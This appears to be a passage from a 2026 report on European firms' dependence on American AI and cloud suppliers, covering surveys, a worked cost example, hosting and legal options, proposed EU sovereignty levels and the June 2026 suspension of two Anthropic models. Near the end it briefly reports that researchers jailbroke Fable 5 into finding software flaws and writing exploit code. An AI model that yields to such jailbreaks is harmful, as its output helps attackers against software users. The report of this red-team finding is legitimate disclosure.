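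Both institutes measured how dependent firms feel, but firms may not know how dependent they are. According to heise online's *Companies massively underestimate their AI dependencies*, IBM found that only 10 per cent of companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 13 per cent in Germany, understood well how they depended on AI suppliers, models and infrastructure. IBM has an interest in finding this problem because it sells products and advice to firms that have it, but the finding is plausible, since a firm can easily miss a model inside software it bought.

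*Europe's Race to Tech Readiness* (Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the data company Statista on what firms were doing about their dependence. It draws on telephone interviews with 555 senior managers in twelve European countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, conducted between April 1 and May 8, before the suspension. Managers could pick two descriptions of their company's spending on AI and technology sovereignty. About three-quarters called it a precaution against geopolitical or regulatory risk, 42 per cent linked it to compliance, and 13 per cent saw it as directly improving the business.

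In Germany, 43 per cent of these managers said their company was already investing to reduce its dependence on non-European technology, and another 36 per cent said it planned to. These companies look much more active than the firms in the ifo survey. But the German companies BCG interviewed all had at least 500 employees, so they can spare people for such projects, and BCG sells advice on carrying them out. Spending on data management or cyber security also counts, so a company can be "investing" and still use the same AI model as before. Most of the German and French companies that were investing or planning to expected to spend less than a fifth of their 2027 IT budget on it, which could mean two per cent or fifteen.

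### What they buy

Between early July and mid-August 2026, the research arm of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, telephoned 603 companies with at least 20 employees. It asked them where they would prefer their AI to come from and which AI applications they use, and firms could give several answers to each question. IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026) reports the preferences, and Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) reports the applications.

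| Country | Would prefer AI from there, 2025 | Would prefer AI from there, 2026 | Use in 2026, among firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | – | 96% | SAP's AI functions 6% |
| France | 38% | 46% | Mistral: no firm |
| United States | 51% | 41% | ChatGPT 76%, Microsoft Copilot 35%, Google Gemini 28%, Meta's Llama 8%, Claude 3% |
| China | 18% | 12% | DeepSeek 2%, Qwen 1% |

In the year that the preference for American AI fell by ten points, use of ChatGPT rose from 70 to 76 per cent, and Copilot and Gemini each gained six or seven points. Almost half the firms would like French AI, but none reported using Mistral, which is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of German firms use AI, or about 340 of the 603. If one in a hundred AI-using firms used Mistral, the chance of finding none among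 340 would be only about 3 per cent.

The question misses some use because it asked about applications. A firm whose accounting program calls a Mistral model in the background would probably name the accounting program, if anything. Most German firms with 20 or more employees are fairly small, so a few large customers of Mistral would hardly show up in the results. With Claude at 3 per cent, few ordinary German firms could have lost a tool they used directly when Anthropic switched off its models in June. This may be one reason why the firms ifo asked in July were so calm.

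An office that uses ChatGPT to draft letters can switch to another chatbot the same afternoon. Switching is harder for companies that build products on a model, because they have written prompts, tests and software around it. GreenPT's *German AI companies and their model providers* (2026) examined 514 German AI companies in June and found that 221 disclose whose model they run, usually in a privacy policy or a list of subcontractors. Of those, about 53 per cent use an American supplier's model, including 18 per cent that use Anthropic's, and about 10 per cent use Mistral's. Around 43 per cent have a model of their own, often alongside a bought one. Across fifteen other European countries, 49 per cent of disclosing firms use an American model.

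GreenPT is a European AI supplier and gains from showing that its rivals depend on America, but it was careful with the count. In a blind check of 40 entries against the companies' websites, it confirmed 34 fully and five in part, and found none that named the wrong main supplier. Among the 185 firms with the strongest evidence, the American share was higher, at about 60 per cent. More than half of the 514 companies disclose nothing, and nobody knows whether they resemble those that do.

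GreenPT is less fair about what it calls the "say-do gap". It found that 173 of the companies advertise German or European data residency, sovereignty or operation on the customer's own machines, and that 72 of those run an American model. An AI company can run Claude in a Frankfurt data centre and still keep a promise of data residency. Some of the 72 are probably misleading their customers about how independent they are, but using an American model does not by itself show this.

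German managers surveyed by BCG named North America (42 per cent) slightly ahead of Europe (40 per cent) as their most important partner region for AI and technology, but expected Europe to lead in future, by 42 per cent to 34. With 130 German interviews, the margin of error is about eight points either way, too wide to tell which region leads now. The forecast also reflects managers' stated intentions, and so far German firms have been moving towards American products. French managers did not expect a shift towards Europe, and 40 per cent still saw their future partnerships mainly in the United States.

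### Differences by size and sector

Large firms feel more dependent than small ones. ZEW found that 60 per cent of information-economy firms with 5 to 19 employees were highly dependent on non-European suppliers in at least one of eight fields of technology, compared with 74 per cent of those with 100 or more. Among manufacturers, the shares were 44 per cent for small firms and 63 per cent for large ones. Daniel Erdsiek, who led the study, warns that small firms may depend just as much but notice it less, because they rarely deal with the foreign supplier themselves.

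Start-ups use Chinese models more than other companies do. In December, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that one German start-up in five uses Chinese models and that more than a third train models of their own. Among AI users in the wider economy, only 2 per cent use DeepSeek and 1 per cent use Qwen. Start-ups have engineers who can run downloaded weights, and they have little old software to rebuild. They also tend to be short of money, which probably matters more to them than where a model comes from. Ecosia, though much older than a start-up, also left Mistral for cheaper Chinese models.

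Dependence varies even more by sector than by firm size. In the ifo survey, 70 per cent of advertising firms called themselves highly dependent on American suppliers, while firms that make or move physical goods reported far less dependence. The pattern in Austria is nearly the same. A chart published by the Austrian economic chamber for its information and consulting division (WKO, 2026) shows that 40 per cent of advertising firms are very strongly dependent on non-European IT suppliers and another 30 per cent rather strongly. For waste and resource management, the shares are 13 and 14 per cent. An advertising agency uses software to produce all its text, pictures and data, whereas a waste company can still send out its lorries without it.

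| Industry of the German AI companies | Companies that disclose | Use an American model | Have their own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, personnel, government and customer service | 28 | 71% | 25% |
| Finance | 22 | 64% | 41% |
| Manufacturing | 21 | 14% | 71% |
| Health and biotechnology | 20 | 10% | 85% |

These GreenPT figures rest on so few companies that adding or removing one shifts a share by about five points, but the difference between 10 and 71 per cent is too large for that to explain. The "own" models of manufacturers and hospital suppliers are mostly narrow ones, such as a program that looks for cracks in photographs of welds. No foreign government can switch off such a program once it runs in the factory. Dependence on the frontier labs is therefore mostly a problem for office work. It is heaviest in law and finance, where a small lead in capability can be worth the most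 and where firms also hold a great deal of other people's confidential information.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. According to Kirschniak and colleagues, 61 per cent of managers in Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic see sovereignty as a source of competitive advantage, against 35 per cent in Germany and 18 per cent in France. The French figure comes from 60 companies with at least 500 employees, while the figure for the four eastern countries comes from 140 companies with at least 100, so company size may explain some of the difference.

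### Why the concern seldom changes a purchase

The simplest reason is that most firms will not accept drawbacks to get German AI. In the survey where 96 per cent wanted it, 64 per cent ruled out any drawback, such as a higher price or fewer functions. A German product would have to match ChatGPT on everything before its origin could win these firms over. Although 87 per cent of firms call origin important in choosing an AI supplier, most would let it decide only between otherwise equal products.

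Firms are a little more willing to make sacrifices for cloud services, which they have bought for longer. Reuters reported on June 17 that nearly 40 per cent of the companies in another Bitkom survey would accept disadvantages for a cloud that processes data only in Germany, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Almost two-thirds of cloud users felt forced by American policy to rethink their cloud strategy. The report came five days after the suspension of the Anthropic models, so most of the companies must have answered before the suspension. But here too, many firms buy from American suppliers despite preferring German ones. The article *Cloud-Paradox* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of firms want a German cloud supplier, while 71 per cent book an American one.

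Many European firms also think they have no choice but to use foreign technology. The consulting company Accenture surveyed 1,928 organisations in 28 countries in July and August 2025, according to Outsourcing Today's *Accenture Report*. AI Data Analytics Network's *European firms seek greater AI sovereignty* reports that 65 per cent of the European organisations said they could not stay competitive without technology from outside Europe. In an earlier ZEW survey of 1,200 German firms, reported in heise online's *Digital sovereignty*, firms attributed their dependence to the lack of European alternatives, the better technology of foreign suppliers and the difficulty of leaving them. They were probably right about the lack of alternatives for office software at the time. That is less true of language models now that a German host rents out Qwen or GLM by the request, though buyers have to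 know that such hosts exist.

Fuest, the president of ifo, concludes that government should be the first customer. *Weekly Backlog Week 35/2026* (2026), published by ayedo, a company that sells European cloud services, reports that he wants better conditions for European suppliers and binding purchase commitments from the public sector. Public purchasing makes sense if each firm is waiting for others to pay for the early, weaker versions of a European product. It would have less effect on a firm that has compared the products and simply prefers the American one.

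Bitkom found that 94 per cent of German firms rule out China as a location for the data centres they use, and 1 per cent prefer it. Those answers concern only the location of data centres, but the low use of Qwen, a Chinese model, suggests that most buyers either don't separate location from model or distrust the model itself.

### Keeping several suppliers

Most of the large firms that spoke to Reuters about American restrictions, such as Siemens, Renault and ChapsVision, combine suppliers or want an alternative ready rather than choosing between capability and control. This approach lets a firm keep using the best model, but the firm must be able to do without it for a while.

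Managers interviewed by BCG described similar measures for two worries that need different remedies. One executive feared that a supplier could block the company's systems and that outsiders could access its customer records. Another company had guarded against being blocked under sanctions by spreading its work over several clouds. A third had begun to hold its own encryption keys so that its technology supplier could not read its data. Holding the keys works well for stored files but not for prompts, which a model has to read.

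Having several suppliers protects a firm only if a single order can't stop them all. The June order covered two models from one company, so a firm that also had a contract with OpenAI could have carried on. If an order covered every American frontier model, the firm would need a fallback, such as an open-weight model it had practised switching to, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

A firm doesn't need such a fallback for everything. Accenture estimated that an average of 36 per cent of AI projects and data need a sovereign approach because of regulation or sensitivity, with higher shares in capital markets and public services. Accenture earns money from such projects, so the true share may well be lower. Either way, a typical company can weigh costs and risks in the ordinary way for most of its AI work.

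### A worked example

Suppose an insurer in Cologne uses a model to process one million small claims a year. It can rent an American closed model that gets 4 per cent of them wrong, or run an open-weight model on a European server that gets 7 per cent wrong. Each mistake costs €5 to correct. The American model makes 30,000 fewer mistakes, so it saves €150,000 a year in corrections.

Now suppose Washington cuts off the insurer's access to the American model for 18 days, about as long as in June. Clerks would have to do the work by hand, which would cost an extra €20,000 a day, or roughly €7 a claim, and €360,000 in total. The American model is still the better choice if the expected annual loss from a cut-off is below €150,000, which means the chance of one such cut-off in a year must be below 150,000 ÷ 360,000, or about 42 per cent. The weaker model would be the better choice only if the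 insurer expected a cut-off more often than about once every two and a half years.

If the insurer has tested a substitute beforehand and can switch to it, each day of the cut-off might cost only €5,000. The whole cut-off would then cost €90,000, which is less than the yearly gain, so the American model is the better choice even if a cut-off happens every year.

| Variant of the example | Yearly gain from the American model | Loss in a cut-off | Break-even chance per year |
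|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days, no substitute | €150,000 | €360,000 | 42% |
| 18 days, tested substitute | €150,000 | €90,000 | None |
| Lead of one point instead of three, no substitute | €50,000 | €360,000 | 14% |
| Lead of one point, tested substitute | €50,000 | €90,000 | 56% |
| 90 days, no substitute | €150,000 | €1,800,000 | 8% |
| 90 days, tested substitute | €150,000 | €450,000 | 33% |

The tested substitute does well only if the cut-off is short. At €5,000 a day, the loss exceeds the gain after 30 days. The €1.8 million figure, however, is too high, because no insurer would process claims by hand for three months. It would find another model within a few weeks, though under pressure and badly prepared.

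Nobody knows p, because one order of this kind is far too little to estimate a yearly rate from. The next could be broader and longer, or might never come, so it is better to choose a plan that works over a wide range of p. The substitute is such a plan if it is cheap. It reduces the loss by €270,000, so at a yearly chance of 10 per cent it is worth €27,000 a year. Renting eight processors around the clock, enough for Large 4, costs about $350,000 a year, far more than the substitute is worth. A contract with a European host that charges by the request, plus a few days of testing each year, would fit the budget.

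The extra price of a better model can easily outweigh its benefit, even before the insurer considers the risk of a cut-off. The gain of €150,000 comes to 15 cents a claim. If a claim has 5,000 tokens of documents and needs an answer of 500, it costs about 6 cents at Fable 5.2's prices and half a cent at Large 4's, and the difference uses up more than a third of the gain (counting a dollar as a euro). If the model also generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the claim costs about 26 cents with Fable and 1.5 cents with Large 4, so the insurer would be worse off with Fable even if it were never cut off. A cheaper American model might still be the better choice.

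The insurer must also know that the three-point lead holds on its own claims, because the lead is the most important number in the calculation. It would have to check roughly 900 claims for each model to tell a 4 per cent error rate from a 7 per cent one with reasonable confidence.

### What the example leaves out

The sums use a cost of €5 for every mistake. In a law firm, one missed precedent can cost more than a year's worth of small errors, which raises the value of the better model. Expected losses also don't show how severe a single loss could be. A loss that a large insurer would barely notice may ruin a company with thin reserves, so that company should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

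Daily costs also rise as an outage continues. In Bitkom's *Cloud-Ausfall würde fast jedes zweite Unternehmen lahmlegen* (2026), 46 per cent of German firms said that a cloud failure would eventually force them to stop operating. Nine per cent would stop at once, and at least a quarter would have stopped within two days. Losing a model usually does less harm than losing the whole cloud, but the harm would be nearly as great for a firm that uses a model in every process. If all its competitors lost the same model on the same day, the firm would not lose customers to them.

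The risk to confidential data doesn't fit into the calculation. A foreign authority or the supplier's staff could read a client's records even when the service is working normally. Having a tested substitute doesn't reduce this risk, because the records have already left the firm. The cost is also hard to state in euros, because the client may never find out, or may sue.

Legal duties can rule out a model however capable it is. A hospital that may not pass patient records to a company under foreign jurisdiction has to choose among the models it can lawfully use, even if another model scores thirty points higher. A manufacturer with American government contracts may likewise have to avoid Chinese weights. Such firms can apply the insurer's calculation only to work that these duties don't cover.

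## What European hosting protects against

Many firms have to keep some records away from foreign authorities, and AI vendors offer them hosting labelled "European", "resident" or "sovereign". These labels cover very different products. One keeps a firm's saved chats in Europe but lets all other data leave, while another runs the whole model on the firm's own machines. The risks to a firm also differ, since a foreign authority may demand its data, it may lose access to the service, or the developer may change or retire the model. A product that protects against one of these risks may offer no protection against the others.

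### What is on sale

The provider of an ordinary account decides where to process prompts and where to store the text. Many small firms whose staff use ChatGPT have accounts of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, only new customers on the Enterprise and Education plans, and some firms that connect their own software to the models, can choose a region. Everyone else has no enforceable promise about location.

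Customers who qualify can have their chats, files, images and backups stored in Europe, meaning the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced the option that February, and Enterprise and Education customers pay nothing extra for it. The commitment covers only stored data, so prompts can still be processed on another continent. OpenAI may also keep billing details, logins and workspace names elsewhere. If an employee uses web search or a connected app, the text goes to another company under that company's terms.

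Since January 2026, OpenAI has also let eligible customers keep inference in Europe. This covers only the graphics processors that run the model. OpenAI warns that work done on ordinary processors, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF or Word file, may still happen outside the region. If a Munich law firm uploads a client's contract, the full text may therefore be extracted elsewhere before the model reads it in Europe. Regional processing can also limit the choice of models. Customers who choose the United Arab Emirates get GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna but not the newer GPT-6 models, though OpenAI lists no such limit for Europe.

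Amazon offers a stricter version, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. Sifted's *Europe is a digital colony* (2026) reports that Amazon describes it as an entirely independent entity that operates in the EU. However, Amazon still owns it.

In other services, a European company runs American technology. SAP, the German software company, offers the public sector a service called OpenAI for Germany, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026, *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*). In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software. In such arrangements, the European operator employs the staff and controls the data centre, while the American partner supplies the software and its updates.

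A firm can also buy from a European company that runs the model itself. Mistral's European option also has an exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors, the companies that do part of the work for it. A firm that buys Mistral's Large 4 from Microsoft is dealing with an American company.

Finally, a firm can run downloaded model weights itself, as most of Mistral's customers already do in their own data centres and cloud accounts. These exceptions then no longer apply, but the firm has to pay for hardware and security staff. If its cloud account is with Amazon, it still has an American supplier.

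### What American law can reach

The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) names the Patriot Act, the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) as American laws that make it easier for the government to access data. The CLOUD Act and FISA matter most to a European firm that rents a model.

The CLOUD Act of 2018, which serves criminal investigations, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin and refused to give to American prosecutors. The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. Investigators need a court's approval to read the content of messages, and the provider can object. The word "control" matters most to customers, because if an American company can open a file in its Frankfurt data centre, an American court can order it to do so.

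Section 702 of FISA lets US intelligence agencies target non-Americans outside the United States for surveillance, and compel American service providers to help, without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general rules once a year. The provider normally has to keep the demand secret, so the customer does not find out. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done several times.

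The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data remain protected there. In July 2020, in the Schrems II case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the United States did not give enough protection. The judges found that surveillance under Section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. They therefore struck down the Privacy Shield, the agreement that thousands of companies relied on for transfers to the United States. Companies could still use standard contract clauses, but only after checking whether American law would prevent the clauses from protecting the data.

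The current EU–US Data Privacy Framework is meant to answer both objections. In October 2022 President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate, and created a court to review Europeans' complaints. In July 2023 the Commission decided that American companies that join the framework protect personal data adequately. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision. He lost in September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework's legal foundation is not very solid, because any president can revoke Biden's order limiting surveillance.

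The framework makes data transfers lawful, but an American authority can still demand the data. It also covers only personal data, so a machine builder's drawings fall outside it. In its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission treats the framework as being in force but says it "does not remove sovereignty concerns" about dependence on foreign providers.

The risk that American agencies could read a firm's prompts matters more to a defence supplier, or to a bank with clients under American sanctions, than to a furniture maker, whose prompts they have little reason to read.

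### Hosting against the three dangers

| Hosting | A foreign authority demands the data | Someone withdraws the service | The maker changes or retires the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global processing by an American company | No protection | No protection | No protection beyond the notice in the contract |
| American company, storage in Europe | Very little, since the company still controls the data | No protection | Same |
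| American company, storage and inference in Europe | Little, unless the company truly cannot read the data | No protection | Same |
| American technology, European operator | Good, if only the operator can read the data | Partial: installed software keeps running, but without updates | Weak, since the American partner decides |
| European company's service | Good against American demands, if no American parent or sub-processor has the data | Good against Washington, but the company itself can stop | Good for open weights, which the customer can take to another host |
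| Weights on the firm's own machines | Strong: the authority has to ask the firm | Strong for the copy it holds | Strong: nobody else can alter the copy |

European hosting protects least against a provider withdrawing access. According to *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had no practical way in June to exclude only foreigners from a shared cloud, so hosting in Frankfurt made no difference.

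A spokesperson for Amazon told Sifted that the company can answer a legal demand only where it is technically able to, and that nobody, including Amazon's staff, can access customer data in its European Sovereign Cloud. This is a serious argument under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that a provider controls. But it holds only as long as the technical barrier does, and customers have to trust that Amazon will not weaken that barrier or be forced to. Critics call such products "sovereignty washing". That seems too harsh for a cloud whose operator cannot access customer data, but fair for one that merely stores files in Ireland and is sold as independent.

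The protection a European operator offers depends largely on where the model runs. Suppose a European operator runs a ministry's cloud in Hamburg on American software, and Washington forbids further support. The software would keep working for a while, but the operator would soon lack security updates. A closed model would keep working only if the operator had a working copy of its weights and could run them without the maker. Buyers should ask about this first, because a European operator that only passes prompts to an American service gives no protection against withdrawal.

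European ownership is not complete protection either. The CLOUD Act applies to companies under American jurisdiction, which may include a European company with an American subsidiary and American customers. Even a firm that runs its own machines can receive an American order if it has a branch in New York, but it then knows about the order and can consult its lawyers before deciding what to do.

Firms talk less about changes to the model, which are probably the most common of the three dangers. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, note that a provider can change its prices overnight and its model's behaviour without notice. They cite Anthropic's move from a flat rate to charging by use, which disrupted the budgets of companies building on its models. A firm can protect itself by staying able to switch, but they point out that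 a product tuned closely to one model usually works better than one that must run on several. A firm that holds a model's weights can tune its product to that model as closely as it likes, but it will have to redo part of that work to move to a better one.

### A safety rule that needs the data

It is hard for anyone to demand data that a provider deletes immediately, so banks, hospitals and law firms often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 broke with this practice.

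Anthropic has a real safety argument. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports evidence of attempted misuse over the preceding months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some attackers had stolen business customers' login credentials, so any single request appeared to come from a legitimate firm.

The same 30 days of retention also put the customer's data at risk, because someone could steal, subpoena or accidentally read the stored copies. The Cologne insurer, with a million claims a year, would have about 82,000 claims stored at any time. An American court could order the company holding them to hand them over. If the claims were not stored, an authority would have to intercept them as they arrived, which is legally and technically harder.

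Buying through another seller doesn't avoid the data retention rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on every platform that sells them, including the three big clouds. If a firm has set Bedrock to retain no data, AWS rejects its requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 with an error. Older models such as Opus 4.8 still work without retention, so the customer must choose between the better model and the stricter data policy.

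The rule also conflicts with Amazon's promise that none of its employees can access customer data in its sovereign cloud, because the standard terms for Fable 5 on Bedrock let Amazon's staff review prompts. To sell Fable in such a cloud, an operator would need a special arrangement with Anthropic or would have to weaken its promise about access.

In September Anthropic proposed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases this autumn. Until then, the exemption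 it has granted some business customers covers only their internal applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic's proposal.

The compromise gives up some safety. A bank has good reason to catch a thief using its credentials, but a company that is itself the attacker would receive the warning about its own conduct and could ignore it. Anthropic keeps its real-time filters and its power to enforce its usage policy, which reduces this problem, but the filters missed the pattern over many days.

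European firms gain less control from the system than American firms do. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, and the banks it names are American. The storage services it lists belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which, like Anthropic, are under US jurisdiction. Holding its own encryption keys helps protect a firm against an order to the cloud company, but the monitoring software has to read the text, so the text will be unencrypted on someone's machine at some point.

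None of this would arise if the firm ran the model on its own server, but no lab would be monitoring the model's use either. A thief who got into that server could use the model for weeks unnoticed by any lab.

### French certificates and EU levels

Governments have tried to define "sovereign" in terms that buyers can check, and France has gone furthest. Since 2022, SecNumCloud, a certificate from the French cybersecurity agency, has included rules to protect against foreign law as well as technical security rules. The provider must have its head office in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may not hold more than 24 per cent each or 39 per cent together. American technology is allowed if a European company runs it, and S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a service built on Google's software. Hospitals in France may need a certified provider, but SecNumCloud is a French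 scheme and does not bind hospitals in other EU countries such as Germany.

The EU has still not adopted an EU-wide certificate, although its cybersecurity agency published a first draft in December 2020. The Commission then asked for a clause in the certificate's highest level to keep data out of reach of foreign law by requiring providers to be based in Europe and have mostly European owners. Member states disagreed about this requirement. EUISS reads the clause as an admission that keeping data in Europe does not by itself protect the data from foreign intelligence services.

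The Commission created its own five-level scale to grade bidders' sovereignty for a €180 million cloud tender that it opened in October 2025. The scale binds only bidders for that contract. On June 3, 2026, nine days before the Anthropic suspension, the Commission proposed putting a similar scale into law through the Cloud and AI Development Act. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Covington, describes the proposal's four "Union assurance levels".

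| Level | Main requirements for the cloud provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign state |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too; an EU cloud certificate; audits of foreign software; a foreign-controlled provider must keep foreign authorities away from the data and protect the service from foreign sanctions and trade controls |
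| 3 | European ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries |
| 4 | European ownership and control without exception, and effective control over all software components |

Nearly every cloud company that sells to the public sector would have to meet level 1. Governments would require a higher level only after a risk assessment, in fields such as energy, health care, transport and defence. Private companies in some of these fields could make the same assessment, and the Commission could later require them to.

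Level 1 protects against the three dangers little better than data residency does. Its clause on security flaws looks aimed at China, which requires companies to report such flaws. Level 2 is more demanding, but it is hard to see how an American company could promise to escape American trade controls. If it defied an order like the one in June, its managers in the United States would be breaking the law. Level 2 also asks European providers to separate themselves from their subsidiaries abroad, which suggests the Commission does not think European ownership is enough.

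The exception at level 3 will be contested. The Commission could approve a country only if, among other things, the country has an EU data protection decision, keeps its market open to European clouds and cannot force providers to degrade or disrupt their service. The United States has a data protection decision. But after the June order, it is very difficult to argue that it cannot force providers to degrade or disrupt their service, even though the order applied to a model maker and not a cloud company.

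Even level 4 covers only the cloud, so a service can meet every requirement while hosting a model from outside Europe. A ministry could run Qwen on a level 4 service and be fully protected against foreign access and withdrawal, but the model would still have the biases from its training in China.

The proposal also lets authorities favour European technology when choosing a supplier, but the law firm's reading of the explanatory text suggests this preference is worth at most 15 points out of 120. A clearly better or cheaper bidder would still win.

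The levels do not yet apply to anyone. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the Act as a proposal on November 18, and reported support from several European groups and complaints, mostly from outside the EU, that it is discriminatory. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament said the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after the Act enters into force, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

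Some advocates of digital independence are unimpressed by the proposal. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect it to preserve the status quo. One complaint is that it presents foreign dependence as a question of sovereignty but treats it with the methods of information security. A risk assessment covers what could go wrong with one service, so it would not consider whether many individually reasonable purchases leave three companies in control of the market.

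### Does the dependence lie in the cloud?

Kaltheuner and Saari work with the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. They argue that Europe's debate is about the wrong layer of the AI stack. A model is trained once, but inference happens every day, in the cloud. By the Commission's figures, three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there.

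Kaltheuner and Saari's first case is DeepL, which trained its own models in Sweden, processed its customers' data on its own servers and made this a main selling point. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using Amazon's cloud as well. They explain this as a sensible decision by a company with few alternatives. DeepL's large customers want the same service on every continent, live voice translation would be too slow if signals had to travel to Sweden and back, and a company preparing to go on the stock market does not want to borrow heavily for data centres. Amazon also has an online marketplace where big firms already buy software. DeepL's chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, nevertheless later backed Mensch's case for building models in Europe.

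SAP's OpenAI for Germany is an example of a service that is marketed as sovereign but relies on an American cloud. The labs that make the best closed models sell them through the hyperscalers, which also finance the labs and supply their computing power. European clouds cannot offer these models, so a German ministry that wants GPT has to go through Microsoft or another American company, even if its contract is with SAP.

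European clouds are left with open-weight models, and Kaltheuner and Saari describe a circular problem with hosting them. A host has to reserve expensive processors for a large model before it has customers for it. Amazon can use idle processors for its own work, but a European host loses the money it spent on them. So European hosts offered smaller and older models, which attracted few customers. In June, the largest model at IONOS was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had last been among the leading models in mid-2024.

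The IONOS case is already out of date. By the autumn, IONOS, Mistral and Melious were all renting out newer Chinese models. Kaltheuner and Saari warned that these catalogues change fast, and European hosts seem to be getting out of the trap, at least for customers in Europe who don't need the very best model. DeepL's reasons for going to Amazon are harder to remove, because no European host has data centres on every inhabited continent, as Amazon does.

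Their other evidence concerns public money. They think a model trained at the large computing sites Europe plans will probably end up running on a hyperscaler's machines. For inference sites, only the big American labs have enough demand to fill them. They cite Apto, an Italian project that took on large AI companies as its main customers and is the only data centre project in the European Investment Fund's infrastructure portfolio. If they are right, taxpayers are sharing the risk of building capacity for the companies that Europe wanted to depend on less.

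SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. It looked at twelve of the world's leading AI start-ups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Armangau reports in *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns* that eleven relied on Nvidia's hardware, ten on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and nine also offered their models on those companies' platforms. Since several of the twelve are American, the numbers describe the industry more than they describe Europe. They also predate most of Mistral's own data centres.

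According to SOMO's report, the European Parliament picked Claude to manage its digital archives, but it could choose only among models available through Amazon, because Amazon had the EU's cloud contract. A storage purchase made years earlier had in effect narrowed the Parliament's choice of model.

Cloud companies have responded to critics in general, though not to the AI Now Institute. Amazon's answer is that it cannot hand over data it cannot read. Customers like DeepL also chose Amazon because it did something no European company could. Kaltheuner and Saari accept this second point, but they do not accept the conclusion that Amazon simply has the better product, since it also controls the marketplace and makes leaving difficult. The Commission is looking into this through three investigations of cloud services, which it opened in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's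 law on dominant online platforms. Two of them will decide whether particular providers are gatekeepers with extra duties.

Amazon's technical answer does not address the second half of the complaint. Even if Amazon could not read any European prompts, it could still decide which models its customers see, what they pay and how hard it is to leave. Encryption would have protected the Parliament's archives, but it would not have given the Parliament another model to choose from.

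## The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, an order from the American government suspended two Anthropic models for everyone in one evening, three days after their release. The order lasted less than three weeks. A cloud company can also narrow its customers' choice of models, but slowly, through its catalogue and prices.

### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets selected organisations find and repair flaws in important software before attackers find them.

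Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Their report reached the government. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays this account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Press reports also mentioned a ninety-minute ultimatum.

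The letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

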